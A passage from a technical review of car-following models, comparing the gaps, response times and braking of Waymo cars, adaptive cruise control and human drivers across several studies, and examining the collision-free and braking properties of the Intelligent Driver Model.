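Hu and colleagues studied Waymo cars, which they class as Level 4, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. They do not say whether a safety driver was at the wheel. Their 196 AV–HV, 274 HV–AV and 1,032 HV–HV pairs come from 20-second clips, mostly recorded on city streets in sunny daytime weather. They excluded pairs affected by heavy vehicles, lane changes, traffic signals or stop signs. No clip contains more than one Waymo car, so the data include no AV–AV pairs.

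The difference is easiest to see at a standstill, where the average jam spacing (the gap plus one vehicle length) was 10.0 m for Waymo cars, 7.88 m for people behind other human drivers and 6.73 m for people behind Waymo cars. The corresponding average fitted minimum gaps s0, which exclude the vehicle length, were about 5.2, 3.3 and 2.2 m. Waymo cars also had the longest fitted desired time gap T, and both their T and s0 were significantly larger than those of people following people.

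Hu and colleagues described the headways in moving traffic with a log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the headway follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The last three columns of the table follow from the two fitted curves.

| Follower | μ | σ | Median headway (s) | Mean headway (s) | Share below 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 1.25 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 10% |
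| Human driver | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 27% |

Slow traffic accounts for much of this difference. Hu and colleagues sorted the headways into four speed ranges between 0.5 and 20.5 m/s. The Waymo cars had longer headways than human drivers in every range, but the difference shrank as speed rose. The jam spacing explains part of this, because headway is distance divided by speed. The extra 2.1 m that a Waymo car leaves at a standstill adds 0.7 seconds to its headway at 3 m/s but only 0.1 seconds at 18 m/s, whereas a longer T adds about the same amount at every speed.

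Headways varied about as much among the Waymo cars as among the human drivers, with standard deviations of about 1.7 and 1.6 seconds, even though one piece of software drove all the Waymo cars and hundreds of different people drove the others. Hu and colleagues conclude that the software does not aim at a constant headway. Some of the spread probably also comes from pooling clips at different speeds.

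Hu and colleagues also measured response times, defined as the time a follower takes to adjust its speed to a stimulus, including any deliberate delay. They used a wavelet transform, which detects abrupt changes in a speed record, such as the moment a standing car starts to accelerate. The average response time was 2.42 seconds for Waymo cars, 1.80 seconds for people behind human drivers and 1.84 seconds for people behind Waymo cars. The Waymo cars were slower to respond in all five types of change they distinguished, although one of the differences was only marginally significant.

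Hu and colleagues infer that the Waymo cars delay on purpose, because an automated car needs about as long as a person to perceive and decide, and has no foot to move. But the long response times may just reflect long time gaps. In a simple model that Newell proposed in 2002, the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, and the same delay determines how much the gap grows with speed. A car with a longer time gap then responds later without any separate decision to wait. The response times therefore add little evidence that the Waymo cars are cautious.

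The first 1,000 clips date from 2019, so the fitted T and s0 describe the software of that time. Waymo can change either value with an update.

### Automated cars on three freeways

Beigi, Li and colleagues make the same comparison at higher speeds in *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, a poster that the FHWA published in 2026. They fitted the IDM to 59 automated cars, 59 human-driven cars and 59 large human-driven vehicles from the TGSIM data, recorded on Interstates 90/94 and 294 in Illinois and Interstate 395 in Washington, DC. The poster does not give the automation level. Most of the automated cars were probably not driverless, because those in the TGSIM data for Interstate 294 are at Level 1 and the contract that funded the work concerns driver assistance.

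Beigi and colleagues fitted all six parameters, including the exponent δ, with a genetic algorithm that scored positions and speeds together. The table gives the average parameter values and the steady-state gap they imply at 20 m/s.

| Vehicle | T (s) | s0 (m) | v0 (m/s) | δ | Fit error (RMSE) | Steady gap at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven cars | 1.462 | 3.62 | 27.99 | 4.19 | 3.39 | 37.8 |
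| Automated cars | 1.529 | 3.64 | 27.98 | 4.06 | 3.12 | 39.7 |
| Large vehicles | 1.871 | 3.54 | 24.80 | 4.02 | 5.49 | 53.8 |

At 20 m/s, the automated cars' desired gap s0 + vT is 3.64 + 20 × 1.529 = 34.2 m. Dividing this by √(1 − (20/27.98)^4.06) = 0.863 gives a steady gap of 39.7 m. The automated cars' average T is 0.07 seconds longer than the human-driven cars', and their steady gap is 1.9 m longer.

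The typical error of a single fit, 3.1 to 3.4 (presumably in metres), is larger than this difference. An average over 59 vehicles can be more precise than any one fit, so the fit error alone does not rule out a real difference. But the poster gives no standard deviations or significance tests for the parameters. If T had a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds within each group, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.09 seconds, more than the difference itself. The data are therefore consistent with automated and human-driven cars keeping the same gap.

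The large vehicles do stand out, with a steady gap 16 m longer than that of the human-driven cars. About 9 m of this comes from their longer T. The other 7 m comes mostly from their lower desired speed v0 of 24.8 m/s, because the IDM lengthens the gap as a vehicle approaches v0, and 20 m/s is already fairly close to it.

The s0 values are less reliable because they are nearly identical for all three vehicle types and freeway recordings contain few standstills. They may reflect the search range of 1 to 5 m more than how the vehicles were driven. The search range for T was 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and Bafandkar and Talebpour's odd distribution of T for cars also begins at 0.5 seconds. Both of them worked on the poster, which makes it more likely that a search limit produced that distribution.

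The steady gaps in the table differ from the vehicles' average gaps because the gap formula is not linear in v0. Suppose two drivers have T = 1.5 s, s0 = 3.6 m and δ = 4, but one has a desired speed of 22 m/s and the other 34 m/s. At 20 m/s, their steady gaps are 59.7 m and 35.8 m, an average of 47.7 m. A driver with the average desired speed of 28 m/s would keep only 39.1 m. A driver whose fitted v0 is below 20 m/s has no steady gap at that speed. The average gap has to be calculated from each vehicle's own gap.

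Beigi and colleagues also report that a larger share of automated cars raised capacity in their simulations. The steady gaps alone would slightly reduce it. With a vehicle length of 5 m, the average automated car would allow about 1,610 vehicles per hour per lane at 20 m/s, and the average human-driven car about 1,680. The simulated gain must have another source, such as automated cars replacing trucks or disturbing the flow less.

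### Longer headways at low speed, shorter ones at high speed

Lyu and colleagues fitted all four pair types with one method. The table gives the average fitted values in their test set.

| Pair type | T (s) | s0 (m) | v0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV–HV | 1.99 | 2.41 | 23.7 |
| AV–AV | 1.43 | 4.91 | 29.1 |
| HV–HV | 1.35 | 2.43 | 22.0 |
| HV–AV | 1.01 | 0.39 | 13.6 |

Lyu and colleagues generated parameters suited to speeds of 10, 20 and 30 m/s and computed each follower's steady-state headway at each speed. At 10 m/s, automated followers had longer headways than human followers. At 20 and 30 m/s they had shorter ones, whether or not the leader was automated, even though T alone suggests that automated followers are more cautious. The computed headways broadly matched those observed in nearly steady traffic at the same speeds.

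The averages in the table hide this reversal. Together with the average exponents, they imply a steady gap at 20 m/s of 64 m for AV–HV pairs and 59 m for HV–HV pairs, which is the wrong order. For HV–AV pairs they imply no steady gap at that speed, because the average desired speed is only 13.6 m/s. A simulation that gave every vehicle the average parameters of its type would therefore make automated cars too cautious on a highway.

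Flow on a lane is the inverse of the average headway, so in these results automated vehicles reduce flow at 10 m/s and raise it at 20 and 30 m/s. Congested traffic is slow, so automated vehicles help least where extra capacity would be most useful.

Lyu and colleagues warn that the vehicles recorded at high speed were also on different roads, so the shorter headways of automated followers at 20 and 30 m/s may partly reflect the highway data sets they come from. Their "AV" category also mixes driverless cars with driver assistance. The AV–AV pairs probably come almost entirely from the adaptive cruise control in OpenACC, because its experiments ran several such cars in a row, whereas a Waymo clip contains only one automated car. The difference in T between AV–HV and AV–AV pairs, 1.99 against 1.43 seconds, may therefore reflect the type of automation in the follower and have little to do with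 whether the leader is automated.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Before companies released recordings of driverless cars, field data on automated following came almost entirely from adaptive cruise control. Hu and colleagues contrast their Waymo headways with those in OpenACC, which have two separate peaks, one at the controllers' longest gap setting and one at the shortest. T in such data therefore depends on which setting the driver or experimenter chose. At 20 m/s, changing the setting by one second changes the gap by 20 m, ten times the difference between automated and human-driven cars on the three freeways. The same car can follow more closely or less closely than people do, so there is no general answer to whether cruise control follows more closely.

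| Study | Automated vehicles | Roads | Automated followers compared with human followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Waymo cars, Level 4 | Mostly city streets | Longer T, s0 and headways |
| Beigi and colleagues | Level not stated, probably driver assistance | Three US freeways | T 0.07 s longer, s0 the same |
| Lyu and colleagues | Level 4 test cars and adaptive cruise control | City streets, highways and test tracks | Longer headways at 10 m/s, shorter at 20 and 30 m/s |

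Speed accounts for part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues recorded mostly slow traffic and found longer gaps, as Lyu and colleagues did at 10 m/s. In the Waymo data, the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles also shrinks as speed increases. A change of vehicle cannot be the cause, because the Waymo data cover the same vehicles at all speeds.

But speed cannot explain everything, because the two studies' results differ near 20 m/s, where their speed ranges overlap. Between 15.5 and 20.5 m/s, the Waymo cars still had longer headways than human drivers, but at 20 m/s in the pooled data, automated followers had shorter ones. The most likely reason is that the vehicles differ. A single OpenACC run lasts about 1,000 seconds and yields about 62 times as many overlapping four-second segments as a 20-second Waymo clip. At speeds that city clips rarely reach, cruise control can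 easily dominate the pooled results.

The choice of error measure adds further uncertainty. Changing only the measure shifted T by a quarter of a second for one Stuttgart driver, and Hu and colleagues used a different one from Beigi and colleagues. Differences in T within one study are therefore more reliable than differences between studies.

There is good evidence that driverless cars leave longer gaps than people in slow city traffic, at least with the software of around 2019. There is little comparable evidence for freeways, which are rare in the Waymo data. Recording the same driverless fleet on both city streets and freeways would separate the effect of speed from that of the vehicle, but none of these studies did so.

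### People driving behind automated cars

People may also drive differently when the car in front is automated. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) describes two traffic simulations that assume human drivers leave a longer gap behind automated vehicles. One uses a gap of 2.4 seconds behind an automated vehicle and 1.8 seconds behind a human-driven one. The other adds up to 10 m to the gap behind an automated vehicle. Neither rule was based on measurements, and most measurements since then show that people leave the same gap behind both kinds of vehicle or a shorter one behind automated vehicles.

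In the Waymo data, Hu and colleagues found that people stopped about 1.1 m closer to a Waymo car than to a human-driven one, and the difference in the fitted s0 was significant. They suggest that drivers were curious about the Waymo cars. They found no significant difference in T, headway or response time once traffic was moving.

Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) also analysed the Waymo data but reached a different conclusion. Reddy and colleagues report that Wen's team found an average headway of 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 seconds behind human drivers. In *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) call the two analyses contradictory and attribute the contradiction to the small sample.

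The two results conflict less than they appear to. If headways have a standard deviation of about 1.6 seconds across pairs, as Hu and colleagues' log-normal curve suggests, the difference in mean headway between 274 and 1,032 pairs has a standard error of about 0.11 seconds. A true difference of 0.15 seconds, the size Wen, Cui and Jian found, would then usually go undetected, so Hu and colleagues' result does not exclude it. Such an effect would be small, changing the gap by 1.5 m for a car travelling at 10 m/s.

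To get a larger sample, Li and colleagues used the Lyft recordings, in which 20 self-driving cars drove a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, over four months. They extracted 29,449 HV–AV pairs and 42,892 HV–HV pairs, totaling 460 hours and about 15,000 km. The distributions of time gaps behind the two kinds of leader differed clearly, but the paper's main purpose was to prepare the data, and it does not explain the difference.

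The two groups of clips differ slightly even on one route. The distances and durations that Li and colleagues report give an average speed of 32 km/h behind automated cars and 34 km/h behind human drivers, and an average clip length of 27 seconds and 20 seconds respectively. In 64% of the HV–AV clips but only 56% of the HV–HV clips, the follower accelerated, decelerated and followed steadily at some point, which Li and colleagues regard as the minimum for fitting all IDM parameters. A fit to both groups would therefore recover some parameters better behind automated leaders, regardless of how the drivers behaved.

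*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* combines the Lyft data with NGSIM and reports that the mean and variance of headways fall when people follow an automated vehicle. Its statistical model accounts for road type, time of day, lane and data source. However, NGSIM dates from 2005 and contains no automated vehicles, so all the drivers following automated vehicles come from the Lyft route.

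Lyu and colleagues found a shorter T for HV–AV pairs (1.01 seconds) than for HV–HV pairs (1.35 seconds), but this is weaker evidence. The average desired speed is 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) for the HV–AV pairs and 22.0 m/s (79 km/h) for the HV–HV pairs, so the two groups probably drove on different kinds of road. The average minimum gap of 0.39 m behind automated cars also conflicts with the Waymo data, where drivers actually stopped and the gap was about 2.2 m.

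Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond behavioural change*, question whether drivers behave differently behind automated vehicles. They point out that many studies find shorter headways there and attribute them to changed behaviour, although other factors, such as how the leader drives, may be at work. Reddy and colleagues cite a field test in which drivers followed a car that used either an automated or a human speed profile. Behind the automated profile, the followers' speed varied 19% less and their acceleration 24% less. The drivers could not tell the profiles apart, so the difference did not come from a changed opinion of the leader.

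### Appearance and driving style in a simulator

Road recordings cannot separate what a driver thinks of an automated car from how that car moves. Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the two in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each of 47 drivers, aged from 25 to over 70, took part in four scenarios. The other vehicles either looked like automated cars or did not, and drove either like automated cars or like people. The automated style kept strictly to the speed limit and held constant gaps, while the human style slightly exceeded the limit and varied the gaps.

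The drivers first passed on-ramps and junctions, where they met vehicles with the scenario's appearance and driving style. They then followed a car along 5.5 km of single-lane road for about six minutes. That car copied the motion of a platoon that drove at 30, 50 and 70 km/h and braked to a stop once, so the recording contained all the phases needed to fit the IDM. Only the leader's appearance changed with the scenario in this part, so the experiment tested the effect of driving style only through expectations the drivers had formed earlier.

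Reddy and colleagues fitted the IDM and a variant, the IDM+, to each drive separately by minimising the error in the gap. The IDM combines the free-road acceleration with the acceleration that the leader allows, whereas the IDM+ applies the lower of the two. The researchers then used regression models to estimate how the leader and the driver affected each parameter.

| Effect | s0, IDM (m) | s0, IDM+ (m) | T, IDM (s) | T, IDM+ (s) |
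|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader looks automated | −1.34 | −1.56 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Traffic drove in the automated style | −0.35 | −0.24 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Both together, in addition | +1.35 | +1.45 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| Driver aged 70 or over | +4.10 | +3.67 | +0.87 | +1.11 |

Appearance had a significant effect on s0 in both models, but neither appearance nor driving style had a significant effect on T. Reddy and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that people kept shorter time headways behind automated vehicles. They base this on the median T, which was 0.45 seconds shorter when the leader both looked automated and belonged to traffic that drove like automated vehicles. They acknowledge in the discussion that this difference was not statistically significant. A more reliable result is that T varied less between drivers in that scenario than in the one with only human-like vehicles.

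Even the effect on s0 is uncertain. The estimate of −1.34 m applies to following a car that looks automated in traffic that drives like humans. When the traffic also drives like automated vehicles, the coefficients add up to −0.34 m in the IDM and −0.35 m in the IDM+, leaving aside the terms for the driver's trust in automation. The combined term is not significant, so the true effect in that traffic could be anywhere between −1.34 m and about −0.34 m, or somewhat outside that range. The order of the drives had a larger effect than the leader's appearance. People's s0 was at least 2.1 m shorter on their second and fourth drives than on their first, probably because they had become used to the simulator.

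The fits were also loose, with a typical error of 14 m, a quarter of the average spacing of 56.5 m. That spacing is about three seconds even at the leader's top speed of 70 km/h, so many participants were hardly following closely enough to reveal a desired time gap. In the IDM, an automated-looking leader also lowered the fitted desired speed v0 by 6 km/h. This lengthens the steady gap, which partly offsets the shorter s0 once traffic is moving.

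The results for automated cars compare as follows.

| Source | Leader | Moving gap, compared with following a human-driven car | Standstill gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Waymo car | No significant difference | About 1.1 m shorter |
| Wen, Cui and Jian | Waymo car | Headway 0.15 s shorter | Not reported here |
| Lyu and colleagues | Mixed, mostly city streets | T 0.34 s shorter, partly because of the road | s0 2.0 m shorter, poorly determined |
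| Reddy and colleagues | Simulated car | No significant difference | s0 1.3 to 1.6 m shorter, less in the fully automated scenario |

People seem to stop closer to an automated car than to a human-driven one, based on a road study and a simulator study. It is unclear whether they also follow more closely while driving.

The findings may conflict partly because people react in opposite ways. In a field test that Reddy and colleagues review, drivers who believed in automated vehicles followed a recognisable one more closely, while sceptics stayed further back. Neither group changed its headway when the automated car looked ordinary. The average change across both groups can therefore be close to zero even when most drivers have adapted, and it will vary between studies with the participants' opinions. In the Delft experiment, greater trust in automation was likewise associated with a smaller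 s0 behind automated-looking cars, but the association was only marginally significant in the IDM and not significant in the IDM+.

Drivers may also copy the traffic around them. In another simulator experiment in Reddy and colleagues' review, the automated vehicles looked ordinary but kept short headways. Participants' median headway fell from 2.09 seconds with no automated vehicles to 1.70 seconds when half the traffic was automated and 1.35 seconds when all of it was. If this also happens on real roads, the human T fitted today will change as the share of automated vehicles grows. Whether it rises or falls would depend on how those vehicles drive, and cautious Waymo-style traffic could lengthen people's gaps.

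### Following automated trucks

Gaps behind automated vehicles can also change even if nobody drives differently. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* describes an experiment at the University of New South Wales in which 63 drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets drove along a simulated motorway. Automated trucks, travelling in groups of two or three, made up 20% to 80% of the generated traffic.

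As the share of trucks rose from 20% to 80%, the share of following time that people spent at time gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. The study attributes this to people following trucks more often, for 8% of their following time at the lowest truck share and 48% at the highest. They kept these short gaps 13% of the time behind trucks and 28% of the time behind cars. For each type of leader, the share of time at short gaps did not change significantly as the share of trucks rose.

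The mix of lead vehicles probably explains only part of the fall in short gaps. The study estimates that short gaps become 1.6 percentage points rarer for every 10 points of extra time behind trucks, so the 40 extra points account for about 6 of the 10 points by which short gaps fell. The rest matches small declines behind both cars and trucks, which the experiment was too small to distinguish from chance.

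An IDM fit to 487 episodes of close following used one T for each driver and a common factor on T for driving behind trucks. The factor was 1.11, which raised the median steady time gap at 26 m/s from 1.58 seconds behind cars to 1.73 seconds behind trucks. The difference was not significant, and including the factor did not improve predictions for episodes held back from the fit. However, drivers closed up less often behind trucks, spending 39% of their time there at a gap below 3 seconds, compared with 56% behind cars.

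A desired time gap T fitted only to close following therefore misses most of this effect. The same could happen with automated cars, because selecting following pairs removes drivers who hang back or change lanes to avoid the vehicle ahead. Simulations that change only T for each pair type would also miss the effect.

The experiment included no human-driven trucks, so it cannot show whether people kept back because the trucks were automated or because they were large. Drivers do not always leave longer gaps behind larger vehicles. The study cites road measurements in which drivers followed vans and light trucks more closely than cars, apparently because they could not see the traffic ahead. Virtual reality may also have lengthened the gaps, because people in headsets tend to underestimate distances.

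## Comfortable deceleration and actual braking

The freeway comparison by Beigi and colleagues and the pooled comparison by Lyu and colleagues have conflicting results on braking as well as gaps. Automated vehicles have the highest comfortable deceleration b of any group in the freeway study, but in the pooled study automated followers have a lower b than human followers. In the IDM, a high b means late braking, not strong brakes or quick reactions.

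### How b sets the braking

In a fast approach to a standing obstacle, the IDM's braking of v⁴/(4bs²) can also be written as

(v²/2s)² / b.

The constant deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle is v²/2s, which Treiber and Kesting call the kinematic deceleration. A car at 20 m/s with 100 m to go needs 400/200 = 2 m/s². The IDM squares the kinematic deceleration and divides by b, which gives the following braking in four cases.

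| Constant braking needed to stop (m/s²) | IDM braking with b = 1.5 m/s² | IDM braking with b = 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At any given speed and distance, doubling b halves the braking. If the car must brake at 3 m/s² to stop in time, a driver with b = 1.5 m/s² brakes twice as hard as necessary, and a driver with b = 3 m/s² brakes exactly as hard as necessary. If the car needs to brake at only 1 m/s², both drivers brake too gently at first and have to brake harder later, especially the driver with b = 3 m/s².

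The braking that the car needs then changes as the approach goes on. Treiber and Kesting show that it changes at the rate

d(b_kin)/dt = (v b_kin / (s b)) (b − b_kin),

where b_kin stands for v²/2s. If b_kin is above b, the driver overreacts and b_kin falls. If it is below b, the driver underreacts and b_kin rises. Either way it drifts towards b, so b is the level of braking at which a long approach ends.

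In their example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a traffic light 60 m ahead turns red, so it must decelerate at 1.9 m/s² to stop in time. Solving the equation above gives the speed and braking of three drivers as they approach the light.

| Distance left (m) | b = 1: speed (m/s), braking (m/s²) | b = 2: speed, braking | b = 4: speed, braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.0, 3.5 | 15.0, 1.8 | 15.0, 0.9 |
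| 30 | 8.8, 1.7 | 10.8, 1.9 | 12.4, 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.7, 1.2 | 6.3, 2.0 | 8.2, 2.8 |

The driver with b = 4 is still travelling at 8.2 m/s with 10 m to go and brakes hardest there, while the driver with b = 1 does most of the braking in the first half of the approach. Treiber and Kesting therefore list a low b as part of an "agile, yet safe" driving style.

The full equation also includes the minimum gap s0 and the desired time gap T, which make every driver more cautious. With the textbook's city parameters, the three drivers start braking at 4.7, 2.6 and 1.5 m/s², and the driver with b = 4 never reaches 4 m/s². The order of the drivers stays the same.

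### Comfortable braking, hardest braking and grip

The comfortable deceleration is easily confused with the hardest braking in a recording and with the hardest braking the vehicle can achieve, but typical values differ widely. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) gives a comfortable value of 1.67 m/s² and about 9 m/s² for an emergency stop on a dry road. ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, sets a bound of roughly 5 m/s².

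The hardest braking in a recording depends mostly on the situations the driver met. A driver with b = 1.5 m/s² may never brake harder than that if nothing surprising happens, but may reach 6 m/s² when a queue appears round a bend. A high peak is therefore not evidence of a high b. In a critical situation, a driver with a lower b reaches a higher peak than a driver with a higher b who starts from the same position.

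The IDM can brake hard even when b has no effect. In one of Treiber and Kesting's simulations, a car changes lanes and ends up 10 m in front of another, both travelling at 120 km/h. The desired gap is 35.3 m, so the IDM gives a deceleration of about 12.5 m/s², which is more than tyres can deliver. Because the closing speed is zero, the term containing b is also zero, and the braking comes entirely from s0, T and a.

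The model also brakes harder than necessary behind moving leaders. A car at 20 m/s that is 36 m behind a leader at 15 m/s needs to brake at only 0.35 m/s² to avoid contact if the leader keeps its speed. With b = 1.5 m/s², the closing-speed term alone produces 1.3 m/s² of braking. Treiber and Kesting explain that they built the model for the worst case, in which the leader suddenly brakes to a stop. Human drivers usually assume that this won't happen.

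### Fitted values for automated and human-driven vehicles

The average fitted values in the two comparison studies are as follows.

| Study | Follower | Average b (m/s²) | Standard deviation | Search range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Automated cars | 1.87 | Not given | 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Human-driven cars | 1.65 | Not given | 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Beigi and colleagues | Large vehicles | 1.30 | Not given | 0.5 to 3.0 |
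| Lyu and colleagues | AV–HV | 1.61 | 0.73 | 0.1 to 4.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | AV–AV | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.1 to 4.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | HV–HV | 1.65 | 1.08 | 0.1 to 4.0 |
| Lyu and colleagues | HV–AV | 2.76 | 0.67 | 0.1 to 4.0 |

The derivation implies that Beigi and colleagues' average large vehicle brakes harder than their average automated car, whereas they conclude that automated vehicles are "programmed with more responsive deceleration" than large vehicles. Suppose each of their three average vehicles travels at 20 m/s towards a standing obstacle 100 m ahead, and so needs to brake at 2 m/s² to stop in time. From b alone, the automated car would brake at 2.1 m/s², the human-driven car at 2.4 and the large vehicle at 3.1. With all the fitted parameters in the equation, the figures are 2.4, 2.7 and 4.2 m/s².

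Their wording is right in the sense that the automated car brakes harder towards the end of a long approach, when its braking tends towards 1.9 m/s² and the large vehicle's towards 1.3 m/s². But it has to brake harder then because it slowed down less at the start. A high b may even reflect a slow reaction. The IDM has no reaction time, so if a follower notices a slower vehicle late and then brakes hard, the best-fitting b will be high.

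The difference in b between automated and human-driven cars in the freeway study may also be noise. Freeway recordings contain few of the approaches needed to estimate b. If the data did not constrain b and the search returned random values between 0.5 and 3.0 m/s², the average would be 1.75, and both kinds of car are close to that. With 59 vehicles in each group, the two averages would then differ by 0.22 m/s² or more about one time in ten. The large vehicles' value of 1.30 is too far from 1.75 to be explained this way.

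In the pooled study, automated and human followers behind a human-driven leader differ in comfortable deceleration, b, by only 0.04 m/s², far less than the spread within each group. The lower b for automated followers comes mainly from the AV–AV pairs, which are probably nearly all cars with adaptive cruise control. Road type also matters, since human drivers' b was low on highways and high in towns. For the three pair types other than AV–AV, Lyu and colleagues found that data source mattered less than pair type, and automated followers still tended to have the lower b.

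The most striking value is the HV–AV one, b = 2.76, for people following automated vehicles. At the same speeds and distance, they would initially brake about 40% less hard than people following human-driven vehicles, for whom b = 1.65. But the high b, like this group's low desired speed, is probably largely due to where these people were driving.

For cars with adaptive cruise control, b may not correspond to anything in the controller. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Blauw calibrated a model on the adaptive cruise control of a 2017 Audi A4 and concluded that the system has no intelligent braking strategy like the IDM's and therefore could not handle safety-critical situations. A search algorithm would still return a value of b for such a car, and a simulation with that value would show the car handling emergencies that the real controller leaves to the driver. This finding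 covers one car model, but the automated cars recorded on Interstate 294 also had only driver assistance.

### Why the IDM does not collide

Treiber and colleagues attribute the absence of collisions to this braking strategy. For a car approaching a standing obstacle, the reason follows from the equations above. The needed deceleration b_kin always moves towards b, so it never exceeds the larger of b and its starting value. Because v² = 2s × b_kin and b_kin is bounded, the speed must fall to zero as the gap does, so the car cannot reach the obstacle while still moving. The terms with s0 and T add further braking, which makes the car stop about s0 short of the obstacle.

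The argument assumes that time is continuous, that the driver reacts without delay, that the brakes have no limit and that the car starts in a state from which it can still stop. The last assumption matters only if the brakes have a limit, because a car with unlimited brakes can stop within any positive gap.

The model is defined in continuous time, but a simulation recalculates the acceleration at intervals and holds it constant in between, so the car acts on slightly old information. Jin cites an earlier proof that the simplest updating method, which moves a car at its old speed, can produce collisions with a stopped leader. A collision-free model stays collision-free if the simulation updates the speed first and then moves the car at the new speed. Kesting and Treiber's calibration loop moves the car at the average of the old and new speeds, which this guarantee does not cover. With steps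 of a tenth of a second, the 2 m minimum gap s0 should absorb the error. Treiber and Kesting added such a gap to their version of an older model by Gipps for this reason.

The IDM has no reaction delay. If the driver approaching the red light takes one second to react, the car travels 15 m before braking. The deceleration needed to stop then rises from 1.9 to 2.5 m/s², and with b = 1.5 m/s² the IDM's braking rises from 2.3 to 4.2 m/s². The model can make up for a short delay by braking harder. When Kesting and Treiber added a reaction time to their Stuttgart fits, it was harmless up to a critical value slightly below the driver's fitted T. With longer delays, the simulated car hit its leader.

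The fitted T in Stuttgart was between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, which left a thin margin over human reaction time, put at about one second by Kesting and Treiber. They note that the critical delay was fairly high because each test involved only one pair of cars for a few minutes. The simulated drivers with T = 0.5 s in the Interstate 294 distribution would have no margin.

The IDM itself puts no limit on braking. In *Flow to Rare Events*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024) capped it at 4.5 m/s², a value from international rules for automatic emergency braking. They simulated ten time steps per scenario, drawing starting speeds, gaps and the leader's accelerations from distributions fitted to the German HighD recordings. The capped model collided in about 1.3 of every 10,000 scenarios. A second estimate, from a method that deliberately generates dangerous scenarios and corrects for their rarity, was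 1.5 per 10,000. Without the cap, the model would have had practically no collisions.

Ye and colleagues' rate depends on the braking cap and on how the simulated leaders drive, so it doesn't describe the risk of any real vehicle. Lyu and colleagues limit braking to 6 m/s², and Treiber and Kesting use 8 m/s² in one of their emergency simulations. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs to brake at about 5.6 m/s² to stop for a standing obstacle that appears 80 m ahead. It crashes under Ye and colleagues' cap but can stop under the other two.

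A deceleration cap affects a model that brakes late far more than it affects the IDM. Jin tested one on Newell's simplified model of 2002, in which a driver's speed depends only on the spacing. Approaching a stopped car at 30 m/s, the uncapped model waits until the spacing is 55 m and then brakes at almost 19 m/s². With a cap near the comfortable value, the simulated car drove through the stopped car. The cap would have to be about 9.4 m/s² to prevent that. An IDM car that sees the same obstacle from far away brakes early and never needs much more than b, so a cap of 4.5 m/s² would make no difference. The cap matters for the IDM when danger appears suddenly, as when the leader brakes hard or another car cuts in.

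The IDM can avoid a collision from a starting state in which a real car could not stop. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 40 m from a standing obstacle, would have to brake at 11.25 m/s², which is more than a dry road allows, so a real car would crash. An IDM car with b = 1.5 brakes at about 84 m/s² and stops in time, so a simulation would not count a collision. *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* points out that lane changes and on-ramps can often create such starting states in large simulations. Its most extreme example is a stopped car whose minimum gap is set to 16 m but whose actual gap is less than 1 m. The equation makes the car reverse faster and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

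Treiber and Kesting defend the absence of crashes on the grounds that traffic-flow models describe normal driving, while accidents almost always result from exceptional mistakes that the models leave out. They acknowledge that crashes can occur with very unrealistic parameters in specific circumstances. A simulation without collisions is therefore no evidence that the fitted drivers are safe. If a researcher adds a delay or a cap, the number of collisions will depend on those additions as well as on the fitted parameters.

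### Braking too early and rolling back

Jin, by contrast, criticises the IDM for being too cautious. In a simulation with the default parameter values from 2000, a car at 120 km/h started to slow down more than 1,000 m from a stopped vehicle. With a reaction time of one second and constant braking at 1.67 m/s², 366 m would be enough. At exactly the desired speed, the IDM car starts to slow at any distance, because its empty-road acceleration is zero and even a tiny braking term outweighs it. Jin sees a danger at traffic lights, because engineers time the yellow phase on the braking distances of human drivers, and an automated car that needed much more room might not have enough distance to stop.

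The comparison overstates the problem somewhat. At 1,000 m the equation gives a deceleration of at most 0.23 m/s², which is closer to easing off than to braking. Even if the car were still travelling at full speed, it would not have to brake at 1 m/s² until about 480 m, which is 1.3 times Jin's distance instead of 2.7 times. Slowing early also protects the model when its brakes have a limit, as the comparison with Newell's model shows.

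Jin's other objection concerns the last metre. Close to its stopping point, the IDM behaves like a damped spring. Its motion there has the two characteristic rates

λ = (a/s0) (−T ± √(T² − 2s0/a)).

If T² is smaller than 2s0/a, the square root is imaginary and the car oscillates around its stopping point, so its speed briefly becomes negative. With the default values, T² is 2.56 and 2s0/a is 5.48, so the car rolls back slightly at the end of every stop. Jin says that this happens whatever the starting state, but it does depend on the parameters. With T = 1.6 s and s0 = 2 m, a driver whose a exceeds about 1.6 m/s² stops without reversing. The oscillation is small, since each half-cycle reduces the deviation to about 5% of its previous size. Simulators that hold a car at zero speed remove it.

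### Proposed repairs

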